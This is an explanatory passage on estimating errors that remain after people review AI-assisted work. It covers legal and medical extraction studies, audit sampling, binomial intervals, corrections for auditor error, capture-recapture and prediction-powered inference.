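Only the accuracy gains in the first three rows were statistically significant. All three requirements involve searching pages of evidence for a particular fact. The assistant saved less time on the chain of owners, which takes more reasoning, and on the agreement, which is usually in one place.

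Most of the improvement came from fewer false objections. The published rates imply that students working alone missed 22 of 89 real defects and rejected about 144 requirements that the case had met. With the assistant, they missed 14 defects and wrongly rejected about 76 requirements. A court might benefit differently. The Los Angeles court had rejected none of a sample of 92 default-judgment requests, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. Staff who almost never object make few false objections, so to improve their accuracy the assistant would have to help them catch more defects.

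### Why the gains differ

The table below compares these results with a smaller experiment by Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*. Two medical researchers extracted data from clinical trials, half the time with suggestions from a model called LEADS. They took 27% less time with the suggestions.

| | Errors without AI | Errors with AI and a check | Reduction | Source of the reference standard |
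|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues | 11.0% | 9.0% | 18% | Blinded adjudicators who saw both outputs |
| Wang and colleagues | 20% | 15% | 25% | Apparently trial-registry records, applied by two annotators |
| Worledge and colleagues | 11.6% | 6.3% | 46% | Majority of three annotators |
| Chen and colleagues | 17.7% | 2.9% | 83% | Consensus of three clinical reviewers |

Part of the variation comes from the people in the comparison group. The eye-surgery tool was compared with one clinician, while Claude was compared with a pair. Earlier studies that Gartlehner cites found error rates of 34% to 36% when one person extracted data, 16% to 24% when a second person verified it, and 14% to 16% when two people extracted it independently. The same AI workflow would therefore look far better compared with one person than with two people working independently.

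Accuracy may also depend on whether the reviewer can see the source of each answer. The court assistant and the eye-surgery tool both showed the passage behind each answer, so the reviewer could confirm a value without searching for it. The sample outputs in Gartlehner's slides show only the values. None of these experiments compared the same AI with and without source passages, so they can't show how much of the gain came from displaying them. Source passages also can't help much with omissions, because a blank field has no passage attached. This may be one reason missed data remained the main error after people checked Claude's work.

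The reference standard can hide differences altogether. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) asked five reviewers to summarise papers on mpox, sometimes with a summary by OpenAI's o3 model. A single specialist, who didn't know which summaries had involved AI, judged whether each one conveyed the paper's meaning. By that standard, accuracy was 100% both with and without AI.

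*Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"* (Challener and O'Horo, 2026) identifies mistakes in the published data, in a summary that the specialist had scored as accurate. The reviewer had written that a vaccine study began enrolling people in April 2022 instead of August, and had described its 309 mpox cases as 309 vaccinated patients. The comment also points out that the abstracts alone were enough to fill in every field, and that no field asked for numerical results. The trial therefore can't show that AI assistance preserves accuracy on the numbers that a systematic review needs.

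The time saving is also uncertain. Reviewers were 7.9 minutes faster with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 17.3 minutes faster to 1.5 minutes slower. One reviewer also received the same paper twice, and took 58 minutes without AI and 36 minutes with it 11 days later.

### What the check itself contributed

None of these comparisons directly shows how many of the AI's errors the reviewer caught. Calculating that requires the AI's error rate before the check, which Gartlehner and colleagues don't report among their main results. A rate from another study can't be substituted, because different studies' rates lead to opposite conclusions. In a pilot on ten well-reported drug trials, Claude alone was wrong on 3.7% of elements. If that rate had applied to the six live reviews, the human check would have more than doubled the errors, to 9.0%. If the AI had been wrong 27% of the time,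 as in the pancreatic cancer study, the reviewers would have corrected at least two-thirds of its errors.

When a study reports the AI's accuracy alone and after the check on the same items, the remaining-error formula at least sets limits. In the eye-surgery study, the tool was wrong on 5.7% of values and 2.9% were wrong after review. If the clinician never spoiled a correct value, the check repaired 49% of the tool's errors. If the clinician spoiled 1% of correct values, it must have repaired 65% to end up with the same result. The minimum varies with the type of field:

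| Type of field | Wrong before the check | Wrong after | Minimum share of AI errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of the operation | 3.5% | 1.1% | 69% |
| Eye measurements three months later | 6.6% | 3.3% | 50% |
| Complications | 7.4% | 4.4% | 40% |

In the court study, the assistant alone was wrong about 7.3% of the time, averaged over the seven requirements, and students using it were wrong 6.3% of the time. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. If they had caught only half, 3.6 errors per 100 recommendations would have remained. The actual figure was 6.3, so the students must also have overturned nearly 3% of the correct recommendations.

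If the students caught a larger share of the assistant's errors, they must have overturned even more of its correct recommendations. For any catch rate between 50% and 100%, their checking would break even at an AI error rate between 5% and 7%, only slightly below the assistant's actual rate. A somewhat better assistant might therefore have been more accurate without these students, unless they also changed how they checked it. This estimate is rough, because the students' advantage over the assistant alone wasn't statistically significant, and mistakes in the reference standard may have made some of their correct changes look wrong.

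A study can measure the catch rate properly if it saves the AI's raw output. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol for comparing the two methods on 100 pediatric trials, plans to save the raw output of Claude Sonnet 4.6. But its adjudicator will check only the elements on which the AI-assisted and human-only teams still disagree after verification. When a reviewer corrects an AI error, the two teams will usually agree, so most successful catches will fall outside that sample. A catch rate based only on the disagreements would therefore be much too low. The researchers would need to compare the raw output with the final values for every element, and check at least a sample of the agreed values against the original papers.

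## How can the errors left after review be estimated?

Most organisations can't check every finished output against its source, but they can audit a random sample by having someone check it again more thoroughly. The auditor should work from the source document, have more time than the reviewer had, and record an answer before seeing the AI's or the reviewer's, to avoid anchoring. Lijo recommends blind audits of both AI-assisted work and comparable work done without AI. If auditors miss the same share of errors in both, the audit will understate any difference in error rates but won't show one where none exists.

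### Putting an interval around the result

Suppose an auditor checks 200 reviewed invoice fields and finds 8 errors, or 4%. Another sample of 200 might have contained 5 errors or 12, so the estimate needs an interval. The *exact*, or Clopper–Pearson, interval comes directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the error rate at which a sample of 200 would contain 8 or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which a sample would contain 8 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Here the interval runs from 1.7% to 7.7%.

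Most textbooks teach the simpler *Wald* interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.3% to 6.7%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that this interval is unreliable when errors are rare. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a 95% Wald interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 items but only 79.2% with 592. The exact interval always contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is often wider than necessary. For samples of more than 40, Brown and colleagues recommend the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two errors and two correct items to the sample before applying the Wald formula. In the earlier example, it gives 1.9% to 7.9%.

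The Wald interval fails when an audit finds no errors, because it then runs from 0% to 0%. The *rule of three* gives an upper limit of about 3/n instead, where n is the number of items audited. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding no errors in 200 items therefore puts the 95% upper limit at about 1.5%, and a limit of 1% takes about 300 items. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, for samples of more than 30. The 3/n limit is one-sided, and the upper end of a two-sided exact 95% interval is about 3.7/n.

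These formulas assume that errors are independent. By the rule of three, the 140 error-free AI briefs in Lijo's experiment put the error rate below 2.1%, but Lijo calls this bound generous because the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings. Likewise, 200 fields from ten invoices provide less information about the error rate than 200 fields from 200 invoices.

### Why accepted outputs need their own sample

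Some companies recheck only the outputs that a reviewer changed, since those are the ones somebody disputed. This can reveal bad corrections but not missed errors, which are all among the outputs the reviewer accepted.

Consider 10,000 invoice fields, of which the reviewer accepted 9,210 and changed 790. A random sample of 400 would include only about 32 changed fields, so the auditor takes a separate sample from each group:

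| | Accepted | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | 9,210 | 790 |
| Fields audited | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong after review | 10 (3.3%) | 11 (11%) |

Simply adding up the samples gives 21 errors in 400, or 5.25%, which is too high because the audit covered a much larger share of the changed fields. The correct estimate weights each group by its size:

0.921 × 3.33% + 0.079 × 11% = 3.9%

The 95% interval is about 2.0% to 5.9%.

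If the company saved the AI's original entries, the audit also measures the reviewer's catch rate on natural errors. Suppose the AI was right on the 11 changed fields that are now wrong, and wrong on the other 89. Then the reviewer caught errors in 0.079 × 89% = 7.0% of all fields and missed them in 0.921 × 3.33% = 3.1%, which gives a catch rate of 70%. The interval for this rate is wide, about 57% to 83%, mainly because the audit found only 10 missed errors.

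An auditor can also sample risky outputs more heavily, then weight each audited output by 1 divided by its chance of selection. For example, an auditor might check 10% of 2,000 risky outputs and find 20 errors, then check 2.5% of the other 8,000 and find 2. Each error in the first group stands for 10 and each in the second for 40, so the estimate is 200 + 80 = 280 errors, or 2.8%. The two errors in the second group account for over a quarter of this estimate, and finding one more or one fewer there would change it by 40 errors, or 0.4 percentage points.

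Weighting cannot correct for a group of items that had no chance of selection. Chew and Williams (2026) make this point in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* about projects that send items to an adjudicator when two people disagree. The adjudicator should also see some items on which the two people agreed. Whoever draws the sample should record each item's chance of selection at the time, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

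### A rule for accepting 200 audited items

An audit often has to end in a decision, and the decision rule can be much stricter or looser than its designers intended. Devane, Briel and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol for a core outcome set for pharmacological treatments in hospitalised patients*, published a decision rule for COSAVRI, a project to agree on what trials of treatments for viral respiratory infections should measure. An AI tool extracts data from published trials, and people check a random sample of 200 items or 10% of the total, whichever is greater. The team accepts the extraction if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is at most 8%. Devane and colleagues state that this rule has about 80% power when the true error rate is 5%, meaning an extraction with that error rate would pass about four times in five.

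With 200 items, the binomial distribution gives a much lower figure. The protocol doesn't specify the type of interval, but neither common choice comes close to 80%:

| Interval | Most errors that pass in 200 | Chance of passing if 5% are wrong | Smallest sample for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 8 | 33% | About 545 |
| Wald | 9 | 45% | About 430 |

The Agresti–Coull interval also allows at most 8 errors, so the exact interval's extra width doesn't explain the low figure. Because errors come in whole numbers, the chance of passing moves up and down slightly as the sample grows. With the exact interval, it stays above 80% only once the sample reaches about 600 items.

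The protocol's calculation suggests why the 80% figure is wrong. Devane and colleagues chose 200 items because that gives a margin of about 3 percentage points around an error rate of 5%. A sample with exactly 5% errors therefore has an upper limit of almost exactly 8%. But when the true rate is 5%, roughly half of samples will contain more than 5% errors, so the chance of passing can't be much above one half. For the chance of passing to be about 80% with 200 items and the exact interval, the true error rate would have to be about 3.2%.

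Under a second condition, the sample also fails if its observed error rate is above 5%, so 31 errors in 545 items (5.7%) would pass on the upper limit but fail on the observed rate. If the team applies both conditions, an extraction with a true error rate of 5% will pass a single check only about half the time, however large the sample. To raise that to 80%, the team would have to drop the second condition and enlarge the sample.

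These mistakes mostly waste time rather than reduce accuracy. With the exact interval, an extraction with a true error rate of 8% would pass a 200-item check only about 2% of the time. Sample size is also less of a problem for large projects, because a 10% sample of 6,000 items is already 600. After a failure, the team can enlarge the sample and recalculate, which might bring the overall chance of passing closer to 80%, but every new attempt gives a worse extraction another chance to pass.

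### When the auditor makes mistakes

Auditors miss errors and raise false alarms too. If an auditor has a catch rate of s and a false-alarm rate of f, then:

flagged rate = true rate × s + (1 − true rate) × f

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose an auditor with a 70% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 5% of reviewed outputs. The estimated true error rate is (5 − 1) / (70 − 1), or 5.8%. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the estimate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag, and if it is 6%, the estimate is negative.

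The correction is therefore only as accurate as the estimates of s and f, which usually come from a test with planted errors. If that test produced one false alarm on 100 correct items, f could be as high as 5.4%. With a catch rate of 70% and 5% of outputs flagged, the corrected rate could be anything from zero to 7.1%, before allowing for uncertainty in the other two numbers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when s − f is small, which happens when an auditor can barely tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

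Recent examples mostly involve AI judges, for which the arithmetic is the same. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of a judge's two error rates from only three labelled items in one film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction to a difference between two experimental conditions, which reduced it from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

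*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to calculate such an interval. The researchers used an AI classifier to find pairs of similar comments in reviews of 82 scientific papers. They then drew a random sample of the papers 10,000 times, allowing repeats within each sample. Each time, they also drew new values for the classifier's two error rates, to reflect the size of the test used to estimate them, and applied the correction, setting negative results to zero. The interval was the middle 95% of the results. A company could do the same with invoices and a human auditor.

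The method also assumes that the auditor's rates in the test apply to the audited outputs. That is doubtful after a review, because the easy errors are gone and people tend to miss the same errors. An auditor who catches 70% of planted errors might catch only 50% of those the reviewer missed. In the example with 5% flagged and a 1% false-alarm rate, the true error rate would then be 8.2%, not 5.8%. The catch rate should therefore be measured on errors that have already got past a reviewer.

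A clean audit is less reassuring when the auditor misses many errors. If an auditor with no false alarms flags nothing in n items, the rule of three's upper limit on the error rate becomes 3/(ns), where s is the share of errors the auditor catches. For 200 items, the limit is 2.1% if the auditor catches 70% of errors and 7.5% if the auditor catches 20%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges, argues that a flag rate of zero can't put any limit on the true rate without independent human data. That is right if nobody has measured s on comparable outputs, since an auditor who never flags anything would give the same result.

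### Estimating the errors nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. *Capture-recapture* applies the same idea to two reviewers who work separately. Suppose reviewer A finds 30 errors in a set of documents, reviewer B finds 25, and 15 are on both lists. B found half of A's errors, so B's catch rate appears to be 50%, and B's 25 errors should be half of the total:

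estimated total = 30 × 25 / 15 = 50

The reviewers found 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 different errors, which leaves an estimated 10 unfound. A standard large-sample interval for the total runs from the 40 already found to about 60, so the number unfound could be from 0 to about 20.

The method needs no answer key and no list of all the places where an error could be, so it is useful for omissions from open-ended lists, which an audit of individual rows can't sample. But somebody first has to confirm that the reported errors are real. False alarms rarely appear on both error lists, so leaving them in makes the estimated total too high.

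Shared blind spots have the opposite effect, making the estimate too low. If the documents also contain 50 errors that neither reviewer can recognise, the reviewers' lists will not change, and the estimate will still be 10 unfound errors when the true number is 60.

Less extreme correlations also make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 errors and two reviewers each catch 70, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses. They will both catch about 55 and will find about 85 between them. The estimated total is 70 × 70 / 55.3, or about 89, so the method suggests that about 4 errors remain when there are about 15. The large overlap makes both reviewers' catch rates seem higher than they are. If the reviewers instead divide the work, with one concentrating on dates and the other on totals, their lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

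Two reviewers who have seen the same AI draft probably overlook the same kinds of errors, so a capture-recapture estimate should usually be treated as a minimum. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that few errors remain, though a high one is a good reason to keep looking.

### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

An AI judge can label every reviewed output as right or wrong at little cost, but its labels may be biased. Experts are more reliable but can label only a sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two by using the experts' sample to measure the AI's bias and subtracting it:

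estimate = share of all outputs the AI flags − (share of the sample the AI flags − share of the sample the experts flag)

Suppose an AI judge flags 4.4% of 10,000 reviewed outputs. Experts check a random 400 and find 16 errors (4.0%), while the AI flags 18 of the same 400 (4.5%). In the sample, the AI's rate is 0.5 percentage points too high, so the estimated error rate for all 10,000 is 4.4% − 0.5% = 3.9%.

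The benefit is a narrower interval. With n expert labels and N AI labels, the 95% interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the AI–expert difference / n + variance of the AI labels / N)

If the AI and the experts both flag the same 14 outputs, they disagree on only 6 of the 400, and the margin of error is ±1.3 percentage points. The experts' labels alone would give a margin of ±1.9 points, and reaching ±1.3 without the AI would take about 920 expert labels.

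When errors are rare, a judge has to be very accurate to be useful. A judge that disagreed with the experts on 16 of the 400 outputs would agree with them 96% of the time, yet the margin would be about ±2.0 points, slightly wider than if the AI were ignored. A judge that called every output correct would also agree with the experts 96% of the time. It is more informative to compare the number of disagreements with the number of errors.

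*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) reduces this risk by giving less weight to uninformative AI labels. With enough expert labels, the result should be no worse than using those labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this guarantee can fail in small samples, because the same expert labels are also used to set the weight. For data that follow a bell curve, the AI labels help only if their correlation with the expert labels is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert labels. This minimum is 0.2 for 27 expert labels and 0.1 for 102. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for deciding in advance how many expert labels to collect.

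All of this assumes that the experts are correct. If they miss 30% of the errors and raise no false alarms, the method will estimate an error rate of about 3.9% when the true rate is 5.6%, and adding AI labels won't make the estimate more accurate.

Chew and Williams simulated what happens when the human labels contain mistakes. In each run, an AI labelled 50,000 items, two error-prone people labelled a random tenth of them, and a trusted adjudicator ruled on between a tenth and a quarter of those. The table shows how often a 95% interval for the share of positive items contained the true value:

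| Simulated conditions | Combined human labels treated as correct | Adjudicator's rulings used to correct them |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI and people | 82% | 95% |
| Moderately accurate AI and people | 57% | 95% |
| Weak AI, error-prone people, few rulings | 43% | 94% |

The estimates in the middle column were off by less than a percentage point on average, but they varied far more than the intervals allowed for, about three times as much in the last row. Around 43% of the simulated items were positive, so mistakes in the two directions largely cancelled out. They wouldn't cancel out in an audit of rare errors. If 4% of outputs are wrong, reviewers who catch 90% of errors and wrongly flag 2% of correct outputs will flag 5.5% of all outputs.

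The method in the right-hand column uses the adjudicator's rulings to correct the human labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the AI's. Compared with using only the rulings, this reduced the typical error of the estimate by 19% and 12% in the first two rows, and by 1% in the last, where the human labels added almost no information. The method works only if the chance of selection at each stage is known, and any bias in the adjudicator's rulings carries through to the result. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) instead uses several imperfect human labels per item, but it relies on assumptions that a study's design can't guarantee.

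### What a report on human review should state

A reader needs enough information to recalculate the results and judge whether they apply elsewhere. The right-hand column continues the hypothetical audit of 10,000 invoice fields, with some further invented details:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts as one output, and how many there were | 10,000 invoice fields, including blanks |
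| AI error rate before review | 10.1% (95% interval 8.2% to 12.0%) |
| Override rate | 7.9% |
| Catch rate, and whether the errors were natural or planted | 70% (57% to 83%), natural errors |
| False-alarm rate | 1.0% (0.4% to 1.5%) |
| Remaining error rate | 3.9% (2.0% to 5.9%) |
| How the audit sample was drawn | At random: 300 of 9,210 accepted fields and 100 of 790 changed fields |
| Who set the reference standard, and what they saw | One accountant, who saw the invoices but not the AI's or reviewers' entries |
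| The auditor's own error rates | Caught 76 of 80 planted errors; 2 false alarms on 1,000 correct fields |
| Reviewers and working conditions | Six reviewers, AI entry and invoice both visible, median 40 seconds per field |

If some types of error do more harm than others, the remaining error rate should also be broken down by type. The AI error rate shows whether the review is above the break-even point and by how much, which the remaining error rate alone can't show.

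Anyone who claims that a model no longer needs review should state the highest error rate they would accept and how many audits support the claim. Lijo's checklist applies the rule of three, so supporting a maximum error rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000 audits on the same kind of task, with no errors found.
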